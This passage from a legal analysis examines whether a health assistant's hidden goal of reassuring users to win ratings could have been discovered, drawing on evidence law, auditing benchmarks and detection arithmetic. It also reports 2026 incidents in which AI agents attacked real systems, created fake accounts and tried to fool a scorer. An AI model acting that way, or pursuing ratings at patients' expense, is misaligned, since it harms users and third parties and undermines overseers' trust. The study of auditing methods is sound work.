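The judge could also draw on *Kumho Tire* and ask what the expert would have said at work. For example, would a member of the company's safety team have told managers in 2027 that testing was pointless because no test could find a dangerous goal in the assistant? The company did test the assistant before launch, presumably because someone thought the tests might find a problem.

A judge would probably let this expert explain how the methods work, how often they have failed in experiments and why a careful developer could miss a hidden goal. The judge is much less likely to admit the opinion that every method would have failed, at least without experiments on the assistant itself.

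### "An interpretability audit would have found it"

The patient's expert makes a narrower claim, about one kind of audit, that is easier to test. The expert could give auditors a preserved copy of the assistant and several harmless models, without telling them which was which, and see what they reported. If the auditors identified the goal in the right model and raised no alarm about the others, the expert would have test data on this product. Hindsight could still bias the test, for instance if the auditors had read about the lawsuit.

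Without an experiment of this kind, the opinion is vulnerable to exclusion. The published error rates are poor, and interpretability tools gave the investigator in AuditBench little help. Some methods also raise many false alarms. The appeals court that considered STRmix noted that the software correctly excluded people who had not contributed to a sample 99.1% of the time. No detection method for hidden goals has a comparable record on realistic models. An expert who relied only on planted behaviours in a smaller model would also resemble the experts in *Joiner*, who relied on studies of infant mice.

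Another weakness of interpretability is that researchers must decide what a pattern in the internal numbers means. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, quotes the committee's 2023 note, in which the committee warns forensic experts against claiming certainty "if the methodology is subjective and thus potentially subject to error". Labelling a pattern "seeking approval" is a subjective judgement of this kind. The expert could support the label by suppressing the pattern and measuring whether the assistant's advice improved.

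The patient's expert may therefore have to make a weaker claim. "An audit would have found it" is hard to support, but "an audit had a realistic chance of finding it" might be acceptable if the expert explains the data behind it. The company's expert would also have to claim less, perhaps that "most of these methods would probably have missed it". This hurts the company much more, because it has to prove that the danger could not reasonably be discovered and its expert has conceded that some methods might have worked, while the patient's expert only has to leave open the possibility that the danger could have been discovered.

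If both experts show that their methods are reliable, the judge cannot exclude one just because the other seems more convincing. In *Ruiz-Troche v. Pepsi Cola* (1998), a trial judge excluded a pharmacologist's estimate of how much cocaine a driver had taken because other pharmacologists used a different technique. The appeals court held that this standard was too strict, since *Daubert* does not require judges to decide which competing theory is best.

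### What the judge let Stuart Russell say

A recent ruling on an AI safety expert shows how one court handled such testimony. Musk claimed that OpenAI had broken its commitments as a charity by pursuing profit, and he wanted Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to testify about the risks of AI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on OpenAI's objections in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (25 March 2026).

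Russell offered four opinions: that AI is a powerful and transformative technology; that it carries substantial risks unless people learn more about how it works and how to control it; that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite those risks; and that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude all four under Rule 702 and under Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

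The judge found Russell qualified, noting that he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety. She admitted his opinions on AI's power and risks. OpenAI had objected that Russell gave no opinion on its safety practices, but she held that his testimony could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit.

The judge also admitted Russell's opinion on incentives. OpenAI had called it nothing more than his "say-so" plus an anonymous news article, but she pointed to his long experience in the field, his work on AI safety policy and the evidence he cited of massive private investment in AI.

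Russell's opinion on catastrophe was different because it cited probabilities that AI would cause human extinction. OpenAI objected that the figures were unsourced and that Russell had not analysed them himself. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said at the hearing that Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years. But the judge wrote in her order that Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own opinion. She excluded the opinion because an expert may not simply pass on what other people have said, and because the unsupported probabilities could unfairly prejudice the jury.

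The same order dealt with Paul Wazzan, an expert who had no established method. He had estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions, using factors such as Musk's share of the early funding. OpenAI objected that this was not an accepted methodology and that he had cherry-picked the factors. The judge rejected the first objection because of the peculiarities of valuing Silicon Valley startups and the relatively novel facts of the case. She held that the second went to weight rather than admissibility, and quoted decisions from before the 2023 amendment to support this. Lasker and Leader would presumably want a stricter approach, since they argue that the amendment overruled many decisions that left such weaknesses to the jury.

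The ruling weakens the argument that the field is too young, because the judge did not exclude Russell or Wazzan for working in a new area. But it helps the experts on hidden goals only to a limited extent. It was a pretrial ruling by one trial judge in a dispute about a charity's obligations, not a product liability case, and other judges need not follow it. The judge did not go through the *Daubert* factors for Russell's testimony. Russell also did not have to say what a particular test would have found in a particular model, because no claim depended on it.

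Her reason for excluding the catastrophe opinion does apply here. An expert who recites someone else's detection rates, without examining the experiments or being willing to defend the figures, could have the same problem. Experts may rely on published studies if others in their field reasonably would, but they should be able to explain how the researchers obtained the numbers and why those numbers are relevant to the health assistant.

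### Toyota and the software fault nobody could identify

The lawsuits over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated on their own are a closer comparison. Ida Starr St. John testified that in April 2009 she had stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign in Georgia, and when she took her foot off the brake, the car shot forward and braking did not stop it. It crossed a school yard and hit a brick column. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. The claimant's experts examined the car's software and found many faults, but could not prove that any of them had caused the crash. Judge James Selna decided which of their opinions a jury could hear (*In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing*, Selna, 2013).

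In *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), in the US District Court for the Central District of California, one of the experts, Carl Muckenhirn, found a bug by reading the code. He said it could take the throttle from idle to wide open. Judge Selna excluded all testimony about this "full-throttle bug" because Muckenhirn accepted that someone could test it and nobody had. The claimant's team seems to have found it too late. Selna had already struck out a supplemental report on the bug by another expert, Michael Barr.

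Selna was more lenient about faults that nobody could realistically test. He let Barr explain how parts of the software could stop running and what might happen if they did. He let Muckenhirn testify that corrupted memory can produce unpredictable behaviour, including sudden acceleration. He also let Philip Koopman explain that two supposedly independent checks passed through the same chip, so one failure could defeat both. Toyota objected that Koopman had not reproduced such a failure. But another expert put the number of possible combinations of failed tasks at more than 16 million, and Selna held that experts could not be blamed for failing to "test the untestable".

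He did not let Barr or two other experts testify that software faults had caused this crash. They had reliably identified possible causes, but without a more specific fault, that was not enough to support that conclusion.

The claim about the car's design could still go to trial without an expert to say what had caused the crash. Selna concluded that under Georgia law the claimant did not have to identify a specific defect and could rely on circumstantial evidence. If the jury believed that St. John had not pressed the accelerator, it could infer that something was wrong with the car. Toyota's software kept no record of its own failures, so the lack of any trace of a fault did not show that no fault had occurred. Koopman (2014) notes that he and Barr also testified as software experts in a separate Toyota trial in Oklahoma in October 2013.

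The rulings suggest that both experts on the health assistant should run the relevant tests that the preserved model allows. Suppose the patient's expert finds a pattern in the weights that seems to represent users' approval, but never checks whether suppressing it changes the advice. That finding is much like the full-throttle bug, and a judge could exclude it for the same reason. The company's expert has the same problem if they could have run a known method on the preserved model and did not. Neither expert can reproduce the choices of every auditor who might have examined the assistant in 2027, so a judge should not demand that.

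General testimony was enough for the claim against Toyota to proceed because of what Georgia law required the claimant to prove. It would not be enough for the health company, which has to prove that an audit of this assistant would have failed. Expert evidence that audits often fail does not establish that. If the company had also deleted the 2027 version of the model, the lack of evidence would be inconclusive, as it was with Toyota's missing failure records, and an inconclusive record would not meet the company's burden of proof.

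### Who loses if the judge excludes both experts

In *Joiner*, excluding the experts favoured the defendant because the claimant had to prove causation. In the Missouri example, excluding both experts would probably defeat the company's defence, because the company has to prove that the danger was undiscoverable and jurors cannot work out without an expert what interpretability research could have revealed in 2027.

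The result reverses in states that put the burden on the patient. The table applies only where the point depends on expert evidence about detection and the parties have no other good evidence on it.

| Experts the judge admits | If the company has the burden | If the patient has the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The patient wins the point | The company wins the point |
| Only the company's | The company can win, if the jury believes its expert | The company wins the point |
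| Only the patient's | The patient wins the point | The patient can win, if the jury believes the expert |
| Both | The jury decides, and an even balance favours the patient | The jury decides, and an even balance favours the company |

A company that relies on the state-of-the-art defence should therefore be wary of arguing that the whole field is unreliable. If nobody can say reliably what an audit would have found, the company's expert cannot say that it would have found nothing. The patient could challenge that expert without calling their own expert on detection, but if the judge admitted the company's expert, the patient would have none to respond.

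Excluding all the experts therefore favours whichever side does not have to prove the point, even though it sounds neutral. This does not justify a judge lowering the standard for the company, because the company chose to raise the defence and had the model, the training data and the chance to keep good records.

### England and the continent

English courts also screen expert evidence, but less strictly in civil cases. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party needs the court's permission to call an expert, and the court must restrict expert evidence to what it reasonably requires to resolve the case. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party who pays. If there is a range of opinion on a question, the expert must summarise it in the report and give reasons for their own view. The company's expert therefore could not leave out the views of researchers who think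 audits work reasonably well.

The leading British authority on admissibility is *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case that English courts also follow. A home carer slipped on an icy path while visiting a client. At trial, she called an engineer to give evidence on health and safety practice, including footwear attachments that could have prevented the fall. The UK Supreme Court held that the trial judge had been entitled to hear the engineer. It asked whether the evidence would assist the court, whether the witness was impartial and had the necessary knowledge and experience, and whether the evidence rested on a reliable body of knowledge or experience.

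A lawyer could use the question about a reliable body of knowledge to argue that alignment auditing is too new. That argument probably would not exclude all testimony on the subject, since an expert could explain published methods, experiments and known failures. The difference from American law is clearest when an expert merely asserts a conclusion. In *Joiner* the US Supreme Court treated that as a reason to exclude the opinion, whereas in *Kennedy* the judges said that bare assertion carries little weight. English civil trials of this kind also have no jury to protect from an impressive but unreliable witness.

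England is outside the EU, so the 2024 Directive does not apply there, although British law keeps its own version of the development risks defence. Most claims under the Directive would go to continental courts, which have no close equivalent of *Daubert* in civil cases. In Germany and France the judge typically appoints the expert and is free to reject the expert's conclusions. A German court treats a report a party commissions as part of that party's argument, but the judge must deal with it seriously if it contradicts the appointed expert.

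A continental judge would therefore be unlikely to exclude either opinion about the health assistant at the outset. The judge would instead hear both opinions, question the experts and decide how much each opinion proves. An opinion would still count for less if the expert had skipped an obvious experiment, or had drawn a conclusion about every method from separate tests of a few.

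## How reliable a test must be before a goal counts as discoverable

Suppose both experts testify that one method that existed in 2027 would have exposed the health assistant's dangerous advice in about a third of attempts. The patient's lawyer concludes that the defect was discoverable, and the company's lawyer concludes that it wasn't. More research on auditing would not settle this, because the lawyers disagree about what the law requires.

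Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the company to prove that the state of knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The article sets no success rate for tests, and neither did the European Court of Justice when it interpreted the 1985 wording. The missing rate matters only if the patient's known-risk argument fails, because if that argument succeeds, the company loses however poor the tests were.

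### Three ways to read "could be discovered"

Under the any-chance reading, a defect was discoverable if some accessible method had a real chance of exposing it. The patient wants this reading because it means a method that works a third of the time is enough to defeat the defence.

On the more-likely-than-not reading, a goal counts as discoverable only if some method or combination of methods had a better than even chance of finding it. This reading favors the company if the evidence is about ordinary chat, which succeeded in 35.5% of AuditBench runs, but not if it is about the best tool, which succeeded in 58.0%.

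Under the competent-auditor reading, a defect was discoverable only if a competent auditor would have had good reason to run the right test and believe the result. If the detection rates hurt its case, the company needs this reading to argue that an auditor would have missed the one true warning among many false ones.

| Reading | What the company must prove | A method finds this defect 35.5% of the time | A method finds this defect 58% of the time |
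|---|---|---|---|
| Any chance | No accessible method had a real chance | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| More likely than not | All accessible methods together would probably have missed it | Defence survives, if nothing else adds to the 35.5% | Defence fails |
| Competent auditor | Auditors had no good reason to run the test or to believe it | Depends on false alarms | Depends on false alarms |

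The reading of "discoverable" determines how good a method has to be. If nobody can tell whether any method was that good, the party with the burden of proof loses, whichever reading applies.

The wording of point (e) favours the patient because it says only "could". The European Union used "probable" in the exemption for defects that arise after launch and "likely" in the presumption for very technical cases, so the drafters evidently could have required a probability in point (e) too. In the 1997 case, the Commission argued before the European Court of Justice that a producer must show that "no-one would have been able to discover the defect". The Court did not adopt that phrase, but nothing in its judgment suggests that a method has to work most of the time.

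Taken literally, though, the any-chance reading would abolish the defence, because an auditor who guesses at random has some chance of being right, so every defect would be discoverable. The reading needs a minimum probability, and "a real chance" leaves that minimum vague.

### What courts have done with imperfect tests

The Queen's Bench Division's decision in the blood case, *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), contains the most detailed treatment of this question. In his alternative findings, Mr Justice Burton worked out what would have followed if the defence had depended on finding the infection in each bag of blood, and he applied the more-likely-than-not reading. The surrogate tests' 40% detection rate was below that threshold, so the defence would have succeeded for infections before 1 March 1990.

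The claimants' lawyers objected that percentages were not proof about any particular bag of blood. They wanted the blood authorities to show, for each claimant, that a test would have missed the virus. Burton disagreed. He thought the authorities could rely on the tests having failed more often than not, unless there was specific evidence about a claimant's donation. A health company would have less excuse for relying on statistics, because it can keep a copy of the model and test it again.

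For infections after 1 March 1990, the result depended on which group of infections Burton looked at. Hepatitis C has several genetic types. The first antibody test caught about 90% of donations carrying type 1, but only 32% of those carrying types 2 to 4. About 40% of British infections were type 1, so overall the test caught roughly

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 32% ≈ 55%.

Using that average would have meant rejecting the defence for every claimant, but Burton used the separate figures. The defence failed at once for type 1. The 32% figure would apparently have been low enough to save it for the other types, but he also counted the surrogate tests because he thought they should have been running alongside. Together the tests would have caught about 70% of type 2 and 86% of type 3, so the defence failed for those too.

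Scientists identified the claimants' virus types years later, for the lawsuit. Burton therefore used later knowledge to decide which detection rate applied, but not to decide which tests existed. If a court treated the health assistant the same way, it would use the detection rate for goals like the assistant's, using every method that a laboratory could have combined, rather than AuditBench's average over 14 behaviours.

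These findings carry limited weight. Burton was applying a view of the defence that he had already rejected, so he had little reason to ask whether "could" means "probably would". No higher court reviewed the findings either. Hansard (2001) records that the government decided not to seek leave to appeal, although it thought an appeal might have clarified parts of the judgment.

Other courts have been less exact. CMS's *Richardson v LRC Products Ltd* summarises an English case about a condom that broke. The judge remarked that a producer facing a known kind of defect cannot rely on the defence just because every available test misses some instances of it. So a test need not be perfect for a known kind of defect to count as discoverable, but the judge gave no threshold for other kinds.

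Two courts accepted the defence in cases where they believed no test could have worked. BIICL's *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, a case summary from a British legal research institute, describes a heart patient who received blood from a donor infected with HIV so recently that tests could not yet detect the virus. The Amsterdam court dismissed the claim, which BIICL considers wrong because the risk was known. In an Australian case that Burton discussed, the defence succeeded for oysters carrying hepatitis A because nobody could have found the virus in the particular oysters on sale. The Australian statute is worded differently, and a detection rate of zero satisfies all three readings anyway.

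*Hepatitis and Development Risks* (Salvador Coderch, Seuba and colleagues, 2000) reports that Spain's Supreme Court ordered a laboratory to pay about €300,000 to a patient who caught hepatitis C from blood it had sold in 1986, when no test for the virus existed. But the sale came before the 1988 deadline for writing the 1985 Directive into national law, so the case is a weak guide to interpreting the Directive's wording.

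The competent-auditor reading has the least support. Negligence depends on what a careful person would have done, and courts try to keep negligence out of this defence. In a case about an elastic strap that sprang back and hit a child in the eye, the English Court of Appeal treated negligence, defectiveness and the defence as separate questions, according to a note by the law firm CMS, *Court of Appeal (Pill LJ, Chadwick LJ, Wright J) 21 December 2000*. Even so, a court would have to consider false alarms on any reading, because it would be odd to call a defect discoverable if nobody could have told the true warning from the false ones.

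### Methods that exist but cost too much

A company may concede that a method existed but argue that using it was impractical. Article 11 does not mention cost, whereas Article 9 requires courts to consider "costs and effort" before they order a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable form. The company therefore can't escape liability simply by showing that an audit was expensive.

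In the blood case, the antibody test was known well before it could be used for routine screening. Its maker disclosed the details in April 1989 but could not export it from the United States until late November. Burton thought British centres should have started routine screening by 1 March 1990, allowing time for trials, staffing and building work. If knowledge alone counts, the infection was discoverable in 1989. Burton chose the March 1990 date for his alternative findings, "with some misgiving", because it makes little sense to hold a producer to a precaution it cannot yet take. He admitted that this undermined the European Court of Justice's strict approach to accessible knowledge.

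The cost of testing is rarely a good excuse in the health assistant's case. Sixteen investigations as long as AuditBench's would use about 400,000 tokens, excluding tool output. A company that can train a commercial model can afford that.

The company's argument is stronger for white-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of some of these tools in several stages, tuned by trial and error, before the investigator could use it. Publishing a description of a tool doesn't make it work on the company's own model. If nobody in 2027 knew how to make one work on a model like this, the state of knowledge did not include it. If people knew how and only needed months and a large budget, the company should lose on this point.

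### What sixteen audits would find

If the company's expert testifies that a method finds hidden goals in 35.5% of runs, the patient's lawyer will ask why anyone would stop after one run, since more runs could find a goal that the first one missed.

If every run has a 0.355 chance of finding the goal, and the runs are independent, then sixteen runs find it at least once with probability

1 − 0.645^16 ≈ 0.999.

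The defect would then be discoverable on any reading based only on detection. But the same 35.5% could also arise if the method always finds 35.5% of goals and never finds the others. Sixteen runs would then find exactly what one run finds, and the company's chance of catching its own model's goal would still be 35.5%. Many other mixtures would give the same average, such as finding half of all goals 70% of the time and the other half 1% of the time.

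| How the 35.5% arises | Found in one run | Found at least once in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 35.5% chance in each run | 35.5% | 99.9% |
| Half the goals have a 70% chance in each run, half have 1% | 35.5% | 57% |
| 35.5% of goals are always found, the rest never | 35.5% | 35.5% |

If "discoverable" means that a test would more likely than not have found the goal, the company loses when every goal has an equal chance of detection and wins when detection is all or nothing. With the mixture, it narrowly loses if the judge uses the average detection rate, but a judge who followed Burton's treatment of virus types would ask which half its goal belonged to. An expert could truthfully quote the same average in all three situations.

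A court can't tell from the average detection rate whether every goal is equally likely to be detected or some goals are always detected and others never are, because the average combines variation between runs with variation between goals. Researchers can separate the two by auditing the same model more than once. Two audits of one model will disagree about 46% of the time (2 × 0.355 × 0.645) if every goal is equally likely to be detected, but will never disagree if each goal is either always or never detected.

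Sheshadri and colleagues reported counts that fit neither equal chances nor all-or-nothing detection. If every run had the same chance of success, ordinary chat should have found each behaviour in about 23 of 64 runs, but it found the concern for animal welfare in 60. If detection were all-or-nothing, each model should have produced either 0 or 16 successes, but one of the models biased against AI regulation produced 1.

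Deference to mistaken users is the behaviour closest to the health assistant's, and ordinary chat found it in 17 of 64 runs (27%). If every run had that chance of success, at least one of sixteen runs would find it more than 99% of the time. But the 17 successes are pooled from four models trained in different ways, and most could have come from one or two of them, so the patient's expert would need the count for each model.

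### The problem of false alarms

An auditor can guess the hidden goal correctly without being able to tell that the guess is right. In AuditBench, the researchers could tell which of a run's ten guesses was right because they had planted the behaviour. An auditor of the health assistant would have 160 guesses after sixteen runs, many of them repeats, and no known answer to check them against.

AuditBench cannot show how serious this problem is, because every one of its models has a planted behaviour and so none can produce a false alarm rate. Some invented figures show why the rate matters. Take 10,000 models, of which 1% have a goal like the health assistant's. A method with a detection rate of 58% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags 58 of the 100 models with the goal, and 990 of the 9,900 without it. The share of alarms that are correct is

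58 / (58 + 990) ≈ 5.5%.

The company will argue that nobody "discovers" a defect through an alarm that is wrong about 94% of the time. Repeating the audit makes the problem worse if the auditor acts on any single alarm. With a 10% false alarm rate in each run, sixteen independent runs would raise at least one alarm for about 81% of harmless models. An auditor could instead act only on an alarm that recurs in at least four of the sixteen runs. If every goal has a 35.5% chance of being detected in each run, this rule would flag 87% of the models with the goal and 7% of those without it. In practice, however, false alarms may also recur, for example if the investigator misreads the same harmless habit every time.

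Taking false alarms into account also sets a minimum standard, which the any-chance reading lacks. A program that raised an alarm about every model would detect every hidden goal, but nobody would call that discovery. An alarm has to noticeably raise the probability that the model has the defect. The alarm in the example meets this standard by raising the probability from 1% to 5.5%, but the auditor still has only a weak suspicion.

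How often an alarm is correct depends heavily on the assumed 1%. If 30% of models trained on users' ratings had such a goal, the same method's alarms would be correct about 71% of the time. So the company has to argue that these goals are rare to discredit an alarm. If the patient shows that they are common, both the alarm and the known-risk argument become more credible.

### Following up an alarm

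The patient's best reply is that a positive result need only justify further testing. The surrogate tests for hepatitis produced many false positives, because one of them also reacted to heavy drinking and obesity. Burton, in the Queen's Bench Division, still thought that a positive result could be a "provisional" discovery, and that a blood service could keep the blood for more direct testing later. He also held that routine screening should have begun before a confirmatory test was ready, since everyone knew one would soon follow.

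The comparison is limited because a blood service can throw away a suspicious bag, but no company will throw away a model over a 5.5% chance that it has a hidden goal. A company can, however, run a second test. Suppose that test catches 80% of real cases, has a false alarm rate of 2%, and makes mistakes unrelated to those of the first. It would confirm about 46 of the 58 correctly flagged models and about 20 of the 990 wrongly flagged ones. Roughly 70% of the models flagged by both tests would have the goal.

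But the two tests together would catch only 46 of the 100 models with the goal. Under the more-likely-than-not reading, the company could say that the first test was too noisy to trust and that the two-stage procedure missed more goals than it found. The patient would answer that an auditor can use more runs or more tools in the first stage and rely on the second test to remove the extra false alarms. Burton's practice of counting tests together supports that answer.

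Sheshadri and colleagues followed up alarms in this way when they checked their own models. They had an AI model search 11,060 of the investigators' transcripts for faults that nobody had planted. One suspected fault, the imaginary user replies that led them to retrain some of the models, was real. In a closer test with 20 prompts and 200 responses to each, the worst model wrote such replies in 66.3% of responses before retraining and 0.6% after, and the researchers judged the remaining cases to be false alarms. The other suspected faults reappeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new responses, so the researchers treated them as probable flukes.

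Testing a list of mostly false alarms with thousands of automated responses revealed a real defect. Dismissing the rest of the list was reasonable for a benchmark, but a health company would have to be more careful, because a fault that appears in 0.5% of answers about chest pain could still injure many people.

For the health assistant, the follow-up is fairly easy. If "reassures people to get good ratings" appears anywhere among the 160 guesses, an auditor can give the finished app 2,000 descriptions of urgent symptoms and count the dangerous answers. In the earlier example, the assistant gave false reassurance in response to 200 of them when the rating box was on the screen. The guess alone would not be a discovery, but it would show that the defect "could be discovered", because a known next step would have confirmed it. The company has the better argument only if no follow-up available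 at the time could have distinguished the correct guess from the wrong ones.

### The measurements that would settle it

An expert who wanted to replace the assumptions in these calculations with evidence would need the following:

- The detection rate for this defect in this model, from many repeated runs of each method. If 100 independent runs all failed, the success rate per run would very probably be below 3%.
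- The results for similar goals, reported model by model. The most useful test models would have learned their goals from users' ratings, as the assistant did.
- The overlap between methods. If the same goals escape every tool, combining the tools helps little. In the blood case, American researchers had found to their surprise that the two surrogate tests mostly flagged different donations, which made them worth using together.
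- The false alarm rate on comparable models without the goal, under the same rules, including how many guesses an auditor may submit.
- The accuracy of the follow-up test, especially for dangerous answers that appear in fewer than 1% of conversations.
- The share of models trained on ratings that end up with such a goal. Nobody can get this by counting known cases, because the count leaves out every goal that auditors missed. Researchers could estimate it by training many small assistants on users' ratings and measuring how many give false reassurance when a rating is at stake.

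## What experiments can show about the model in the case

The most useful evidence would be detection rates for goals that arose in ordinary training, as the health assistant's did. Such rates are hard to get because researchers can usually check whether an audit found the right goal only if they planted it themselves. The experts therefore have to use results from planted goals to argue about whether the health assistant's goal could have been detected.

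### Planted goals can be easier or harder to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on thousands of examples of it. Such narrow training can leave traces that show up even on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word internally before it answers an unrelated question. An auditor can find the word by looking inside the model for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation.

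Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless habits in models with about a billion weights: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training until the resulting models showed it about equally often. The most realistic way mixed the examples into the model's original preference training, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This is probably the closest of the seven to training on users' ratings.

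Szablewski and colleagues used several tools, including an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's internal numbers. An investigator using the oracle identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in those made by the realistic method. The rate was also only 16.3% for models that had learned the habit by imitating a trained model's answers. They suggest that the usual planted behaviours are easy to find partly because the training examples are written in an unnatural style.

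The company's expert would welcome these figures, but they come from very small models and from tools that read internal numbers. The researchers also gave the oracle internal numbers from prompts unrelated to the habit, whereas an auditor of a health assistant would use relevant prompts, such as questions about chest pain.

Planted goals can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models often admitted their behaviour when asked, until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, because a more capable model might hide its aims well. But no company deliberately trains its assistant to deny a goal that the company doesn't know about. Any pressure towards denial from users' ratings is probably weaker than training designed to prevent confessions. An auditor might therefore learn more by asking the health assistant about its goals than AuditBench's results suggest.

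### Tools that failed on natural behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator picked out surprising responses that models had given to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma model, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

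The researchers then showed another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of three interpretability tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted behaviour shows up as something foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural one is usually a feature of the conversation itself. The tools' output tended to mention both the feature and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The researchers conclude that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

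This weakens the case of a patient whose expert relies on reading the model's internal numbers. But in the same study, the researchers found thousands of causes by editing prompts, for about one or two dollars per investigation. The health company could have done this with its own test conversations, and removing the rating box is an obvious edit to try. The company can answer that the researchers evaluated only behaviours with a clean, repeatable cause, and that a goal that operates across many different conversations may not have such a cause. The researchers also did not let the tools change anything inside the model, so the study does not show whether suppressing a suspicious pattern would have helped.

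### Making the figures fit the case

American judges require expert evidence to fit the facts of the case, and a detection rate for planted goals fits only if the test models resemble the health assistant in the respects that affect detection. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method, the source of the training data, the underlying model and the behaviour all affected detection. An expert who quotes a rate from AuditBench should be able to compare its models with the assistant on each of these.

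Neither expert can simply assume that the true detection rate is lower or higher than the published one. The company's expert might argue that it is lower because natural goals leave fewer traces, and the patient's expert that it is higher because nobody trained the assistant not to confess. Both guesses are reasonable, but neither expert has measured the combined effect on a model like this one. Under the European Directive, that uncertainty hurts the company.

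Researchers could get a better figure by training new assistants on users' ratings, starting from the same base model, and auditing the ones that turn out to give false reassurance. They would identify the dangerous assistants by testing them on thousands of urgent cases, without having planted anything in them. An audit of the assistant in the case would be more relevant still.

### What exposed the incidents of summer 2026

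Several recent investigations have examined misbehaviour that nobody planted. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

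In one of the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own test transcripts, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also took place in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were trying to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

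Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, although it had published milder examples. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

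The company can use this to show that even a leading laboratory's audits miss serious behaviour before launch. But data traffic and stored transcripts revealed the misbehaviour at AISI and Anthropic, so the incidents help the patient more if the court counts knowledge from the whole period when the company controlled the model.

### Recklessness is different from a hidden goal

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in its own four incidents. It blamed recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that their targets were real. Each model kept trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data, as the testers had told it to. A hidden goal would be one the testers had not set, and it would persist when the task changed.

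The Hugging Face attack is closer to the health assistant's case because the agents tried to get a passing score whether or not they had done the task. The patient's expert could reasonably call that similar to seeking high ratings. But METR investigated only a few days of activity on one set of tests, which is too little to establish that the models pursue scores across situations. The agents also discussed their plans openly on the message board.

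These incidents therefore cannot show how often hidden goals are detected. They are more relevant to the legal question of whether anyone could have discovered dangerous behaviour, since that question doesn't depend on what caused the behaviour.

They also show how easily an investigator can misread a model. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after replaying the transcripts with altered evidence. When it added signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that possibility more often but carried on about as before. It reliably dropped its original plan only when told outright that the internet was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations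 where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A court should therefore not expect to settle much by asking the preserved assistant what it wants.

An expert could replay the patient's conversation a thousand times with the rating box and a thousand times without it. If the false reassurance mostly disappeared without the box, that would be good evidence that the box caused it. This would not prove that anyone could have found the problem in 2027, because the expert already knows which conversation to replay and what to remove.

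### An audit that a court could order

To test discoverability, the court needs auditors who do not know the answer. No procedure for this exists yet, but a sensible one might run as follows:

1. A neutral expert takes custody of the version that answered the patient, including the weights, the hidden instructions, the rating box and the training data. The expert also needs the model from before the training on ratings, because several interpretability tools work by comparing a model with an earlier version.
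2. The parties agree on a list of methods that were accessible in January 2027, when the assistant went on sale, and a second list for March 2029, when it injured the patient. The auditors use the first list and submit their findings before they see the second, so the court gets an answer for either date.
3. Each audit team receives several health assistants without names. Some are harmless controls, such as copies of the same base model trained on doctors' assessments. Others have a planted tendency to reassure people, at about the same rate as the real assistant. Since the training method affects detection so much, researchers should plant it in several ways.
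4. The teams learn what a developer would have known in 2027, including that users rate the answers. They do not learn about the injury or the lawsuit, or how many of the models are dangerous.
5. Each team submits a fixed number of findings per model. Doctors and AI researchers who do not know which model is which then score them, using criteria that the court approved in advance. They record separately whether a team found the dangerous advice and whether it found the goal.

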